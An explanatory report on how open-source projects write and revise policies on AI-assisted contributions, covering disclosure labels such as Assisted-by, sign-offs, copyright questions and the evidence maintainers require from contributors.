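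Maintainers who actively encourage AI use often make AI tools or already use them heavily. Picoclaw's maintainers explain that AI did much of the work to build it. The maintainers of goose, a coding agent, think it would be odd to work on an agent without using one. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, also encourages AI use, but its maintainers warn that models easily produce changes that seem correct but have major flaws unless people guide them properly.

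Even projects that are enthusiastic about AI rarely want to do without human checking. Only nine of the 281 policies set a medium or low level of human involvement. One of these, Gemini Voyager's, doesn't require contributors to understand every line their agent wrote.

### Keep the conversation human

Maintainers are stricter about AI in communication than in code. Of the 119 policies with a rule on AI in communication, 78 (about two-thirds) forbid it. Some maintainers who forbid it still support using AI for code. The maintainers of Vector, a data-processing tool, use AI tools themselves and encourage contributors to do so, but want people to handle conversations themselves.

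Projects object to generated comments partly because they waste time. The maintainers of typescript-eslint, a tool that checks code for mistakes, complain that AI-written descriptions mostly repeat the code changes. They also don't want review to become "babysitting someone's Claude instance". Godot's maintainers see it as a matter of respect, because volunteers who give up time to review a change don't want to talk to a machine.

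AI-written comments deprive maintainers of one of the few signs that a contributor understands the code. But a strict rule against them can shut out people who don't write English well. Godot's maintainers address this by accepting machine translation of text that a person wrote. Zig's maintainers forbid contributors to translate with AI, but let them post in their own language and leave the translation to the reader.

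### How much AI is "substantial"?

Many projects ask contributors to disclose AI use only when they have used it a lot. Docusaurus, a tool for building websites, asks for disclosure if AI wrote a "significant" portion of the code, and the programming language Julia's policy uses the word "substantial". Hora and Robbes criticise such terms as vague. Suppose AI wrote a 40-line function in a 300-line change. That is 13% of the lines, but it might be the only difficult part. Two honest contributors could easily disagree about whether to disclose it, so a maintainer could infer little from the absence of a disclosure.

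A July copy of Godot's *Pull request rules and guidelines* discouraged AI use, prohibited contributions made entirely by AI, and required contributors to disclose any AI use beyond single-line code completion. Godot (2026) had already announced a stricter policy on 30 June, which barred contributors from using AI to write "substantial pieces of code" and allowed it only for menial jobs such as completion or find and replace.

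The maintainers gave three reasons in the announcement: they had too few qualified reviewers, they found it demoralising to give feedback to a machine instead of a possible future maintainer, and they didn't trust heavy users of AI to understand their code well enough to fix it later. Unlike most of these policies, Godot's also covers the maintainers' side by requiring a human to review and approve every pull request before anyone merges it.

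Hora and colleagues report that Godot's maintainers had defined "substantial" by August. The maintainers consider the amount of code, its complexity, the contributor's experience with Godot, the part of the engine the code affects and the risk of merging it. They presume that any change under 15 lines is trivial "unless otherwise shown".

The number helps people with small fixes, who now start with a presumption in their favour. But it leaves several problems:

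- A 12-line change to how the engine manages memory could be complex and risky, so a maintainer might still call it substantial.
- The same change might be acceptable from an experienced contributor but not from a newcomer, who is also less able to judge the risk.
- One sentence of the rule treats changes of 15 lines or fewer as generally trivial, but the next covers only changes under 15 lines, so the status of a 15-line change is unclear.
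- Above 15 lines there is no presumption either way.

The rule also mixes concerns about copyright and quality. The maintainers justify the threshold partly by saying that such short changes can't be subject to copyright, but most of their five factors are about quality. A short change that raises no copyright problem may still crash a game, so line count is a poor measure of that risk, and probably no single number could serve both purposes.

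On 1 December 2026, the makers of GameMaker, another game engine, adopted Godot's guidelines, according to Indie Tooling's *GameMaker adopts Godot's rules for AI contributions* (2026). GameMaker's maintainers now have to apply the same definition. The rules cover people who contribute to GameMaker's code, not developers who use the engine to make their own games.

### What maintainers threaten to do

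Hora and colleagues also recorded the measures that maintainers announce against AI slop. They found 188, of ten kinds.

| Measure | Times found | Share of the 188 |
|---|---|---|
| Close pull requests with little or no review | 91 | 48.4% |
| Ban or block users | 39 | 20.8% |
| Disallow autonomous agents | 26 | 13.8% |
| Restrict new or outside contributors | 9 | 4.8% |
| Require approval before a pull request | 6 | 3.2% |
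| Add instructions for agents | 4 | 2.1% |
| Label pull requests | 4 | 2.1% |
| Limit the number of pull requests | 3 | 1.6% |
| Stop accepting pull requests | 3 | 1.6% |
| Denounce users publicly | 3 | 1.6% |

The percentages here are shares of all the measures found, not of policies. If the researchers counted each measure at most once per policy, about a third of the 281 policies threaten to close pull requests, 14% threaten to ban users, and 9% disallow autonomous agents. Maintainers mostly threaten actions they could already take against any contributor, and very few have set up new procedures.

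Hora and colleagues conclude that autonomous agents "remain largely forbidden". The better support for this is that 189 policies require a high level of human involvement, which an agent working alone couldn't provide. The 26 explicit rules are too few to be strong support, and RedMonk likewise found in the spring that only a handful of policies dealt with such agents.

### Policies under revision

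Hora and colleagues tracked changes to 92 dedicated AI policy files from the 10,000 most popular projects. Maintainers had revised 51% of the files by August 2026, although most were less than eight months old. The median length of the revised files grew from 45 lines to 50.

Only 31 of the 196 commits to these files came with a clear explanation. Eight were about controlling quality, seven about disclosure, five about human accountability and five about making the policy easier to find. Three extended the policy to new activities, such as AI-generated reviews, and three restricted AI use. Two of these restrictions barred AI from issues that maintainers had labelled as easy and supplied with instructions, presumably to keep them for newcomers who wanted to learn.

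Some maintainers have loosened their rules instead. NetBox's maintainers, who develop a tool for documenting computer networks, removed a ban on AI-generated pull requests and added guidance for coding agents. A few others now want more than a promise that somebody checked the work. One described a revision as a way to "gate contributions on evidence, not permission", and another began to require proof that AI-assisted changes work.

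## What do sign-offs and AI-use labels certify?

Contributors often add a line or two of assurance at the end of a commit message. A "Signed-off-by" line certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the work, and an "Assisted-by" or similar label discloses that AI helped. Neither certifies that anybody read the change carefully, although some projects now want the sign-off to cover that too.

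### The Developer Certificate of Origin

In March 2003, the SCO Group, a software company, sued IBM, alleging among other things that IBM had put SCO's Unix code into Linux. Kernel developers kept no systematic record of where each piece of code came from, so they had to search old emails to answer such claims. In May 2004, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development, proposed that everyone who handles a patch sign off on it.

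The Linux kernel's *Sign your work* contains the certificate that the signer agrees to. One of clauses (a), (b) and (c) must be true, and clause (d) always applies.

| Clause | What the signer certifies |
|---|---|
| (a) | They created the contribution "in whole or in part" and have the right to submit it under the licence named in the file |
| (b) | The contribution builds on earlier work that, "to the best of my knowledge", has a suitable open-source licence, and that licence lets them submit their version |
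| (c) | Another person who certified (a), (b) or (c) gave them the contribution directly, and they have not changed it |
| (d) | They understand that the contribution is public, and that the project will keep a record of it, including their personal details, indefinitely |

None of these clauses is about quality. A contributor could truthfully sign off code that doesn't compile, or that they have never read, as long as they had the right to submit it. Clause (c) covers people who pass on someone else's work, such as maintainers forwarding a patch. Many kernel patches therefore have several sign-offs, which record the patch's route into the main code.

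Kernel developers use a different line, "Reviewed-by", to certify review. Anyone who adds it agrees to a "Reviewer's statement of oversight", certifying that they have done a technical review, told the submitter about any concerns, and believe the change is worth including. They don't guarantee that the change works.

A sign-off is also just text. Git, the program that records commits, adds the line when the user includes a short command option, and takes the name from the user's settings. A coding agent that runs this command on someone's computer produces the same line that person would. A cryptographic signature would at least tie the commit to a particular key, but a sign-off doesn't require one.

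### The kernel's rules for AI-written code

The certificate's wording supports the kernel developers' rule that agents may not sign off. Clause (c) covers work handed over by "some other person" who has already certified it, and an agent isn't a person. Someone who submits AI output therefore has to rely on clause (a) or (b).

The Linux kernel's document on AI coding assistants requires the human submitter to review the code, make sure it meets the licensing requirements, add their own sign-off, and take full responsibility for the contribution. The code must be compatible with version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires anyone who distributes a modified kernel to offer its source code.

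Only the sign-off appears in the commit. A maintainer who sees it knows that the kernel's rules required the submitter to review the code, but the DCO itself doesn't mention review. A submitter who signs off AI-written code without reading it breaks the kernel's rules on AI but doesn't necessarily make a false statement under the DCO.

### The short life of "Assisted-by"

Until October 2026, the kernel's developers also asked for a line disclosing AI use. They began arguing about such a label in July 2025, when Gilbert (2025), in *[RFC PATCH] docs*, proposed that contributors disclose automatically generated code in the commit message. Konstantin Ryabitsev, who helps run the kernel's development infrastructure, wasn't convinced, because developers already had plenty of automatically generated code. Kees Cook, another kernel developer, pointed out that the guidelines for academic researchers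 already included a request for details of their tools, and wondered whether the general instructions should repeat it.

The subject came up again later that year at the Maintainers Summit in Tokyo, an invitation-only meeting of about 30 kernel developers. Torvalds doubted that the kernel needed a special tag and suggested that contributors could mention AI in the ordinary commit message text. According to It's FOSS, Sasha Levin promised to write down the agreed rules but did not commit to enforcing them.

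Levin, in *[PATCH v2] docs*, then proposed a 59-line document and a pointer to it in the kernel's README file, so that coding assistants would find and follow its instructions. In January, Lorenzo Stoakes asked for wording that dealt specifically with AI slop. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that Torvalds thought this pointless because people who send slop don't label it. He merged the document on 10 February, according to the file's *History log*, and it shipped with Linux 7.0.

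In that version, contributors had to name both the AI tool and the exact model. The Linux kernel's example was:

```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

Coccinelle and sparse are older programs that analyse or transform code without a language model. Contributors could list such specialised tools, but not basic ones such as editors and compilers. The stated purpose was to track AI's changing role in kernel development.

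Developers soon objected to the model names. In July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* argued that they gave "free advertising" to proprietary software companies and added little or no useful information. He proposed a plain "Assisted-by: LLM" instead. In a note on the patch, Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, said that at least one maintainer had been stripping the tags before applying patches, and asked whether Brauner's proposal would satisfy that maintainer.

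Jeff Layton wanted to drop the requirement for three reasons, quoted in Pinchart's reply (2026): not everyone followed it, it advertised AI companies, and it wasn't clear why kernel developers wanted the information. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, explained why he wanted it. As quoted in Layton's response (2026), he was looking for a "signal" that someone was using a language model, so that he could take it into account in his review. He didn't mind if contributors made up a name for the model.

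Other developers thought it more important to know what the model had done. Jori Koolstra made this point in an exchange with Stoakes (2026) and suggested that the cover letter might be the right place for this information. Someone else on the mailing list asked how much help should trigger the tag, and contrasted a patch generated in one attempt with one that AI wrote but a person carefully reviewed. Both would get the same "Assisted-by: LLM" tag. Ryabitsev (2026) had found that an agent could easily learn to add more detail, as in "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]".

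The Linux kernel's summer version included the plain tag without his extra detail. In October, attendees at the next Maintainers Summit, in Prague, agreed to drop the tag. Only about a tenth of commits in the development cycle at the time had one. Linux Stans reports that some contributors had never read the rule and others didn't disclose their AI use, partly because they feared a backlash. Few maintainers were asking about AI use either, and Corbet told the meeting that the project should enforce the requirement or drop it.

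Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly suggested a "Not-assisted-by" tag instead, and Arnd Bergmann said it would help him decide whom to spend time helping. Its advantage is that a contributor would have to lie to add it to AI-written code. A missing "Assisted-by" tag is harder to interpret, because the contributor may have worked without AI, not known the rule, or hidden their AI use.

Laurent Pinchart argued after the summit that the kernel still needed clear expectations about AI, even if some contributors ignored them. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) quotes Torvalds refusing to make "stupid rules" against using tools. Torvalds expects developers to understand what they submit, whatever they wrote it with. This is a good argument against a ban, but Pinchart was asking for a rule that contributors disclose how they made a patch, which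 wouldn't stop them from using AI.

By early November, the Linux kernel's document no longer contained the tag. The kernel's separate guidelines on tool-generated content still apply. They cover contributions in which a tool created "a meaningful amount of content", such as a new function from a chatbot or a file that a coding assistant generated and a person then cleaned up. If a tool found the problem that a patch fixes, the contributor should mention this in the commit message. Summit participants preferred that contributors put other information about how they made a patch in the cover letter.

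A cover letter reaches reviewers but isn't part of the commit, so someone who studies the code years later would normally have to find the original email in the mailing list's archive. But contributors can explain much more in a cover letter than in a tag. In October, Torvalds posted ten patches that he had made with Claude Code. According to a New Stack report quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), he explained that the assistant had written the implementation, tests and initial documentation, and had reviewed the code under his direction, while he ran the benchmarks himself. An "Assisted-by: LLM" tag would have conveyed almost none of this. Reviewers still found a race condition, a flaw that appears only when simultaneous operations happen in an unlucky order.

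### One commit message, line by line

The OpenInfra Foundation, which hosts OpenStack and other software for running data centres, still wants both kinds of label under a policy that it revised in September 2026. An invented contributor to one of its projects might write:

```
Release the lock when a worker fails to start

If a worker fails to start, the scheduler keeps its lock
and later jobs wait forever. Release the lock in that case.

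I ran into this on a two-machine test cluster. The assistant
wrote the fix and a first version of the test. I rewrote the
test, which fails without the fix and passes with it.

Assisted-By: Claude Code
Signed-Off-By: Ines Kowal <ines@example.org>
```

| Part of the message | What a reviewer can take from it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Title and first paragraph | The problem and the intended fix | Whether the diagnosis is right, and whether a person wrote it |
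| "I ran into this..." | How the problem arose, who wrote what, and a test result that the reviewer can reproduce | Whether Kowal really did these things, and whether she understands the fix |
| Assisted-By | An admission that she used a particular tool | Which lines the tool wrote, and whether she read them |
| Signed-Off-By | A certification, in her name, of the right to submit the change | Whether she or her agent added the line, and whether the code copies someone else's |

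The paragraph that begins "I ran into this" is the most useful part for a reviewer, because it contains claims they can check or ask about. If the test also passes without the fix, either Kowal didn't run it properly or she has misdescribed it. OpenInfra's policy asks contributors for this sort of explanation, including how much of the change came from the tool and any prompts or background that reviewers need.

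OpenInfra also gives the sign-off a broader meaning than the DCO does. Under its policy, the sign-off means that a human takes responsibility for the whole commit, including any AI-generated parts, and the signer must fully understand the work. The same words can therefore hold a contributor to more in one project than in another. A company relying on the sign-offs in several libraries would have to check the policy each project had when the commit was made.

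Kowal would have left out "Assisted-By" if she had not used AI, but she might also have simply forgotten it. Reviewers can remove it too: the policy tells them to consider doing so if people substantially rework the change during review. This is reasonable if little of the AI's code remains, but the final commit may then contain no sign that the work began with AI.

### Other labels

The Apache Software Foundation, which supports several hundred open-source projects, was the first to propose "Generated-By", according to OpenInfra. The kernel, the compiler project LLVM, OpenStack's Nova and others later chose "Assisted-By", to recognise that AI tools help developers in many ways. OpenInfra accepts both labels but recommends "Assisted-By". That label avoids an argument over whether a tool generated a change or only helped with it, but tells reviewers less about how much of the work the tool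 did.

Contributors may also find a "Co-authored-by" line they didn't write in their commits, because some coding agents add it by default. Developers normally use the line to credit another person, whom GitHub then displays as an author of the commit. RustPython's maintainers forbid contributors to use it for AI tools, and the maintainers of Requests want such lines removed. A tool can't share responsibility for the code, so listing it as an author could mislead people about who will answer for it. In OpenInfra's policy, "Co-Authored-By" means that a human contributor takes responsibility for the commit.

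But a contributor who deletes the line also deletes a trace of AI use. Unless they disclose that use elsewhere, later readers can't learn of it from the commit. Researchers lose information too, because studies of how many projects use coding agents rely partly on these traces. Hora and colleagues point out that projects' disclosure rules determine what researchers can measure.

Bioconductor, a collection of software for analysing biological data, treats AI output much like code copied from another project. Its *AI policy and Third Party Code* requires contributors who include a non-trivial amount of either to discuss it with the project, disclose it in the pull request with a line such as "Assisted-by: Name of AI" or "Code copied from: source", and cite the origin in the new code itself. They must also make sure the licence allows redistribution. The citation in the code is an unusual requirement,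 and it can stay next to the AI-written lines even if someone later moves them to another project without the commit history.

In April 2026, Blake Morrison proposed an optional "Acted-By" label to identify people who contribute to the kernel. Kroah-Hartman, writing as Greg KH (2026), quoted the proposal in his reply. Some contributors use a pseudonym in one place and their legal name in another, and the label would have given software a stable identity to attach to their commits. It would not have replaced the sign-off, and the kernel's current document doesn't include it.

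Other projects ask contributors to choose a level of AI involvement on a form. Picoclaw's levels are fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated and mostly human-written, while kornia's are no AI, AI-assisted and AI-generated. The two scales don't match. Someone who used autocompletion for a few lines would choose "mostly human-written" at picoclaw, as would someone who used no AI, but would have to choose "AI-assisted" at kornia. Someone who heavily revised an AI draft would choose "mostly AI-generated" at picoclaw, but might hesitate between "AI-assisted" and "AI-generated" at kornia.

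These levels are more informative than a yes-or-no label. Adding a separate question about how thoroughly the contributor checked the work would make them more useful, and would let picoclaw contributors accurately report AI-written code they haven't read.

Projects are not close to a standard for disclosing AI use. Hora and colleagues found that, of the locations where policies tell contributors to disclose it, 64.7% were the pull request's description and 26.7% were the commit message. Of the items that policies ask for, 46% were a description of how the contributor used AI, 32.8% were the agent's name, and 13% were the extent of AI use. The location matters for later readers because a commit message stays with the code when someone copies the project's history, while a pull request's description stays on GitHub.

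### Can anyone honestly certify AI output?

Suppose Kowal's assistant had produced 60 lines that closely match a file from its training data, and the file's licence forbids reuse. She edits a few lines and signs off. Under clause (a), she has created the contribution "in part" but has no right to submit it. Clause (b) is less strict because it depends on what she knows about the earlier work's licence. But she doesn't know the earlier work exists, so she can hardly have a view on its licence.

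Because contributors can't rule this out, critics conclude that nobody can honestly sign off AI-generated code. QEMU's ban rests partly on the same uncertainty.

Projects that accept sign-offs on AI-generated contributions argue that contributors have always had to judge whether they may submit something. OpenInfra compares AI output with work that belongs to an employer or that a contributor copied from another open-source project. In each case, the contributor must verify that they have the right to submit it. The OpenJS Foundation's legal opinion also supports these sign-offs.

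OpenInfra's policy also says contributors should check that the AI tool's supplier doesn't claim rights over the output. If the tool can block output that resembles public code, or flag it and show the code's licence, they should turn that feature on.

The reply is right that the DCO never guaranteed a clean origin, since a programmer can reproduce a former employer's code from memory without realising it. But the comparison with copied code is weaker, because someone who copies from another project can read its licence, while someone who uses AI output may not know its source. Filters only partly solve this problem, since a supplier can only compare output with code it has collected, and a copy with renamed variables may get through.

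A sign-off on AI-generated code is therefore weaker evidence of the code's origin than a sign-off on handwritten code, even though the signer makes the same promise. The sign-off still gives maintainers someone to contact and a commit to remove if a copyright owner complains. It doesn't make any copying lawful, because a project can infringe copyright even if everyone involved acted in good faith.

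### What if nobody owns the code?

AI output might also belong to nobody. US copyright law protects only what a human author created. In March 2023 guidance, the US Copyright Office told applicants for copyright registration to disclose any AI-generated material beyond a trivial amount and to identify what a human contributed. LPAR quotes the guidance's instruction that an applicant whose text combines human writing with AI output "should claim the portions" that a person wrote. An applicant can also claim a creative arrangement of human and AI material. In a January 2025 report, the Office added that prompts alone generally don't make someone the author of the output.

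Code that nobody owns is much less of a problem for the DCO than copied code, because the contributor doesn't need anyone's permission to submit it. According to OpenInfra's policy, public-domain code is compatible with every open-source licence.

Code without a copyright owner is a bigger problem for enforcing the GPL. Copyright owners can require companies to share their modified versions of a program only because those companies would otherwise have no right to distribute it, so nobody could impose that condition on code without an owner. LPAR argues that by dropping the "Assisted-by" label, the kernel's developers have made it impossible to tell which parts are AI-generated, and therefore impossible to claim US copyright and enforce the GPL.

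This goes too far. The Copyright Office's rule applies only to people who register a work, and adding AI-generated code to the kernel doesn't remove protection from the decades of human-written code already there. The tag would also have been a poor guide for someone applying for registration, because most commits didn't have it, and where it did appear, it covered the whole commit without showing which lines a person had written.

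But LPAR's concern has some basis. Owners of American works generally have to register them before they can sue for infringement in the US. As AI writes more of a program, a developer who wants to enforce the program's licence may have to separate their own work from the AI's, perhaps years after writing it. An explanation like Kowal's would help, as would Bioconductor's notes in the code. At Requests, where contributors must delete the line that names the tool, the developer might have to rely on memory.

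## How can contributors show that they understood and tested the work?

A coding agent can add a one-line label or sign-off, so maintainers need evidence specific to the change to judge whether a contributor understands it and knows that it works. Many now ask for explanations, test results or other material that an honest contributor should be able to supply without much trouble. AI can produce most of this material too, so its value depends on what a maintainer can check.

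### LLVM's human in the loop

LLVM is a collection of software for building compilers, which turn source code into instructions a computer can run. Its developers adopted their first formal policy against nuisance contributions after AI increased their number during 2025, according to LLVM's *[docs] Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*.

LLVM's policy allows contributors to use any tool but requires a "human in the loop" who reads and reviews everything a language model produced before asking anyone else to look at it. That person is responsible for the whole contribution and should be able to discuss it during review. The same rules apply to design proposals, bug reports and comments.

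In *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, the policy's drafter said an earlier version had relied on the "vague notion" of owning a contribution. The new version was meant to ensure that contributors never had to say "I don't know, an LLM did it". Another developer objected that contributors could get around this by forwarding each question to the model and posting its answer, which would waste even more of the reviewer's time. Someone else complained about "giant walls of text" that were often correct but that a person would have cut to a few sentences.

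The draft in that discussion didn't ask contributors to write their own descriptions. The current policy strongly recommends that they do, and asks them to cover the motivation, approach, expected impact and any open questions.

LLVM's developers also forbid agents from posting anything without a person's approval. The one exception is a bot that maintains the files used by Bazel, a tool for building software. This work is narrow and repetitive, and presumably the developers didn't intend to use it to train newcomers.

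### When a contribution costs more than it gives

LLVM's developers call unreviewed AI output an "extractive contribution", a term from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public* for contributions that benefit maintainers less than the effort of reviewing and merging them. The developers' "golden rule" is that a change should be worth more to the project than the effort reviewers spend on it.

A contribution can be extractive even if it was made without AI and contains no mistakes. The Public Knowledge Project (PKP), which makes software for academic publishing, gives the example of a change that benefits a few users but creates a lot of future maintenance work.

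LLVM's maintainers used to review many weak changes anyway, making the same kind of bet on newcomers as Zig's maintainers. In rough terms, a review was worthwhile if:

value of the change + (chance the contributor stays × value of their later work) > cost of the review

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a small fix takes maintainers three hours to review and saves them one hour, and that a contributor who stays will eventually save them 100 hours. If 5% of such contributors stay, the three-hour review saves six hours on average. If AI brings in many people with no interest in the project and the share falls to 1%, the review saves only two hours, so the same fix becomes extractive, meaning that it takes more of the maintainers' time than it saves.

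Evidence from the contributor can affect both sides of this comparison. Good tests shorten the review, and thoughtful answers suggest that the person might stay. But maintainers can't measure these things, and LLVM's developers concede that the factors are "impossible to weigh objectively" and leave the decision to the maintainers. The concept is therefore more useful to maintainers deciding what to review than to contributors who want to know in advance what will be acceptable, although the advice that newcomers start with small changes helps.

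Other projects have borrowed the idea. webpack's *AI Usage Policy*, for a tool that packages code for websites, repeats much of LLVM's text, as do Numba's *AI Tool Use Policy* and PROJ's *AI/LLM tool policy*. webpack's maintainers encourage disclosure but don't require it, and warn that they may doubt a human was in the loop if someone relies heavily on AI without saying so. PKP's developers apply the term to any contribution whose author lacks the skills to understand it. Autoware's *AI contribution policy*, for self-driving software, also credits LLVM with the term.

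### How much must a contributor understand?

EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that also develops software) requires contributors to understand their code and wants a human to write the comments and documentation. Its staff worry that maintainers will end up rewriting code instead of reviewing it if the contributor doesn't understand it. They decided against banning AI because they thought a ban would be impractical to enforce. Their announcement doesn't set a test of understanding, but writing the documentation will at least require contributors to work out what the code does.

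The maintainers of Kyverno, a tool for enforcing rules on computer clusters, began work on their policy after a colleague posted "20 PRs opened in 15 minutes", according to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF). Kyverno's founder, Jim Bugwadia, summed up what he wanted as "Own your commit", and the project extended this to owning the prompt. Ownership includes understanding what the change is meant to do, verifying that it is correct and taking responsibility for the outcome. This is close to the language that LLVM's drafter had found too vague. A contributor can sincerely promise to own a change without telling the reviewer anything new about it.

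Apache DataFusion's developers were more precise about what a contributor need not fully understand. The rule that 2010YOUY01, Garcia Badaracco and colleagues added in *doc* asked authors to understand the core ideas "end-to-end" and to justify the design. It allowed them to include AI-generated parts they didn't fully understand, as long as they pointed these out. In the sample comment, an author says that calling a function seems to work but is unsure whether it is safe to call it several times at once, so a reviewer who knows the function can go straight to that question.

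Version 1.0 of Kornia's policy was much stricter. If a reviewer asked, contributors had to be able to derive the mathematics or explain the logic of any function they submitted. This is reasonable for image-processing code, where a slightly wrong formula can produce a plausible picture. But it also gives contributors a reason to hide what they don't understand, which DataFusion's rule encourages them to admit.

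Apache DataFusion's *Contributor guide* now asks for "meaningful, task-specific human supervision" and rejects unreviewed "AI dumps". The project's developers have moved the details to a separate AI policy.

### Five kinds of evidence

Projects mostly ask for the kinds of evidence below. The times are rough guesses.

| Evidence | What it can show | Cost to an honest contributor | How easily AI could produce it |
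|---|---|---|---|
| A description in the contributor's own words | They know what problem the change solves and why they chose this solution | About 15 minutes, more in a second language | Very easily |
| Answers to reviewers without AI | They can reason about the change when asked something unexpected | A few exchanges, perhaps over several days | Easily, though wrong answers may give it away |
| Test output, screenshots or recordings | The change worked in the conditions tested | Minutes for a log, hours if the test needs special hardware | Easily, but real results are useful whoever ran the test |
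| A link to an accepted issue | The maintainers want the change | Little work, but possibly weeks of waiting | It can add the link, but can't supply the maintainers' agreement |
| Prompts or session logs | What the contributor asked for and what the tool did | Little, unless they contain private material | Automatically |

### Explanations in the contributor's own words

The maintainers of SearXNG, a search engine, require people to write all issues and pull request descriptions themselves (SearXNG's *AI policy*). Kubernetes contributors may not use AI-generated commit messages, according to Cosgrove, in *[ANNOUNCEMENT] Updates to the AI usage policy*.

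The weakness is that a reviewer may not be able to tell whether a person or a model wrote the text. The maintainers of Linebender, a group of graphics projects, say that language models are good at imitating contributors who put in a lot of effort. Maintainers then feel pressure to give more detailed feedback than the person's real effort deserves.

Descriptions are more useful when they contain claims that someone can check. The *AI policy* of Icechunk, a data storage system, offers contributors a sample statement that they have "fully read and validated the changes". A reviewer can do little more than decide whether to believe this. At Autoware, contributors must add a verification statement to any change that will take more than a few minutes to review. The statement covers the AI tool, what they personally reviewed, and which tests, simulations, hardware and edge cases they tried. In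 the project's example, the contributor read all the changes twice, ran the planning simulator on a named scenario, and confirmed that the new tests failed without the fix. A reviewer can't verify the two readings but can repeat the simulation and the tests.

Answers to questions should reveal more than a description, because contributors can't prepare them in advance. Andrew (2026), writing about DataFusion on an Apache mailing list, quoted another developer who, like Zig's maintainers, had received answers from contributors that contained a model's mistakes. Those mistakes showed that the answers came from a model, so this check will catch fewer people as models' answers improve.

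Autoware's maintainers let contributors include an AI-generated analysis in these conversations if they mark it clearly and add their own conclusion. PKP's developers tell contributors not to feed review comments to AI and post the output for another round of review. Neither rule stops someone from presenting a chatbot's answer as their own. A live conversation would be harder to fake, but it would take more of everyone's time, and volunteers are often in different time zones.

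### From statements to proof

Some maintainers ask for evidence that doesn't depend on who wrote the contribution. Hora and colleagues found revisions that asked for "evidence, not permission" and for "proof that AI-assisted PRs actually work", but they don't name the projects. The second demand closely resembles a rule headed "Prove it works" in PostHog's *AI contributions policy*, though whether PostHog is that project is unconfirmed.

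PostHog, which makes software for analysing how people use products, requires contributors to check that a change works from start to finish, not just that the code compiles or passes its tests. For changes to what users see, contributors include a screenshot or recording, ideally one that also covers cases where something goes wrong. For backend changes, they add tests and describe what they tested, how, and which edge cases they considered.

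The *AI Contribution Guidelines* of Coder, a company that makes development tools, call for before-and-after screenshots of visual changes, and terminal or API output for other changes. Coder's maintainers reject contributions without this evidence. But the guidelines apply only when AI is the primary author, so a contributor can avoid them by claiming to have written most of the code. Kornia's maintainers prevented this by requiring test logs from everyone who changed what the code did. They also required a reference implementation in an established library, such as PyTorch or OpenCV, as proof that the AI hadn't invented the algorithm.

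CodeCarbon's *AI contribution policy* and CCExtractor's *AI policy* both draw heavily on kornia's. CCExtractor extracts subtitles from video, and its maintainers add that AI-generated unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, are "not good enough". They expect contributors to run the whole program on real sample files, because AI tends to write the tests after the code.

A contributor might ask an agent to fix a subtitle program that drops the last line of every file. The agent writes a fix and a test that checks whether the program finishes without crashing. The test passes, and the contributor pastes the result into the pull request. But the old program didn't crash either, so the test would have passed without the fix. A useful test would check that the last line appears in the output. It would fail on the old code and pass on the new code, which Autoware's maintainers require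 contributors to confirm.

Contributors can also invent the test output they paste. The project can run the tests itself, but the contributor's log is still of some use before then. At DataFusion, a maintainer has to start the automated tests on a new contributor's pull request, and a missing or obviously wrong log would suggest that the change isn't ready.

The best evidence is something others can reproduce without trusting the contributor. DataFusion's developers generally want benchmark results with any change meant to make the program faster. Apache's *AI Contribution Policy* for Fory, a library for converting data between formats, rules out performance claims without reproducible evidence. LLVM's developers give the example of a pull request with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler optimisation preserves a program's meaning. They call this "a strong signal of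 value and correctness". The proof is strong evidence of correctness, but a correct optimisation can still make too little difference to be worth maintaining.

An agent can produce any of this material by itself, including a valid proof. Maintainers then have good evidence about the code but almost none about the person who sent it. That may be enough for a small bug fix, but it is less satisfactory for a new component that someone will have to maintain for years.

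### Accepted issues and session logs

Kornia's maintainers also required contributors to discuss every change before writing it, and to link to the discussion. Icechunk asks contributors to open an issue before making a large AI-assisted change. The maintainers' agreement shows that somebody wants the work, which tests can't show. Asking first also keeps honest contributors from spending a week on a change the project will refuse. But contributors may wait a long time for a reply, and maintainers have to read the proposals.

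A link to an issue that no maintainer has assessed is much weaker evidence. In *When the Human Disappears* (2026), Leah Wasser, who maintains a bot that credits open-source contributors, describes banning an account that had submitted dozens of pull requests for such issues within hours. She was sure an agent was running it. Even a genuine issue may be off limits. LLVM's maintainers also bar AI from working on issues labelled "good first issue", which they keep for newcomers.

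Prompts and session logs show how a change came about. According to Hora and colleagues, the maintainers of Plate, a text-editing framework, welcome "vibe-coded" pull requests, in which AI does most of the programming, and ask contributors to include prompts or logs if possible. PostHog's pull request form has a section for the agent's context, and most agents fill it in automatically. The developers of txaio, a Python networking library, publish an audit log of AI-assisted work and an archived conversation with Copilot about how to make such records tamper-proof (txaio's *AI Policy*).

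A log of a contributor's session with an AI agent might show that they typed "fix this issue" and submitted the first result, or that they rejected two designs and asked the agent to test a rare case. A reviewer could learn a lot from this about how closely the contributor supervised the work, but not whether they read the final code. The log may also be far longer than the change, and contain passwords or an employer's private code. Contributors can edit a log before posting it, or post only the session that makes them look careful. Logs that a platform keeps are harder to alter.

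### What maintainers say they lose

At EuroPython 2026, a large Python conference, fifteen maintainers discussed AI for more than two hours in a focus group run by pyOpenSci, which supports scientific Python software. The maintainers kept returning to the loss of human connection, and one said, "We need to see the human on the other side." Wasser, who reported on the discussion, had expected to hear about review time.

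Many maintainers enjoyed teaching contributors while helping them turn bug reports into fixes, but now they often couldn't tell whether they were teaching anybody. One maintainer suspected that a contributor was an agent and pressed them about it, but the contributor was a person who had written the text themselves the night before. Wasser also describes contributors who feel so self-sufficient with AI that they keep sending changes and never engage with the maintainers. Others open many pull requests on well-known projects to improve their profiles, a practice known as "karma farming".

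Wasser calls the session a pilot, and its fifteen participants, from core scientific Python and Linux projects, can't show how common these experiences are. The group included people who refuse to use AI and others who have fully embraced it, so the complaint didn't come only from opponents. The complaint helps explain why some maintainers want people to write their own comments even when tests show that the code works. A screen recording may make a review quicker, but it doesn't give maintainers a contributor they can mentor.

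### Who struggles with human-only writing?

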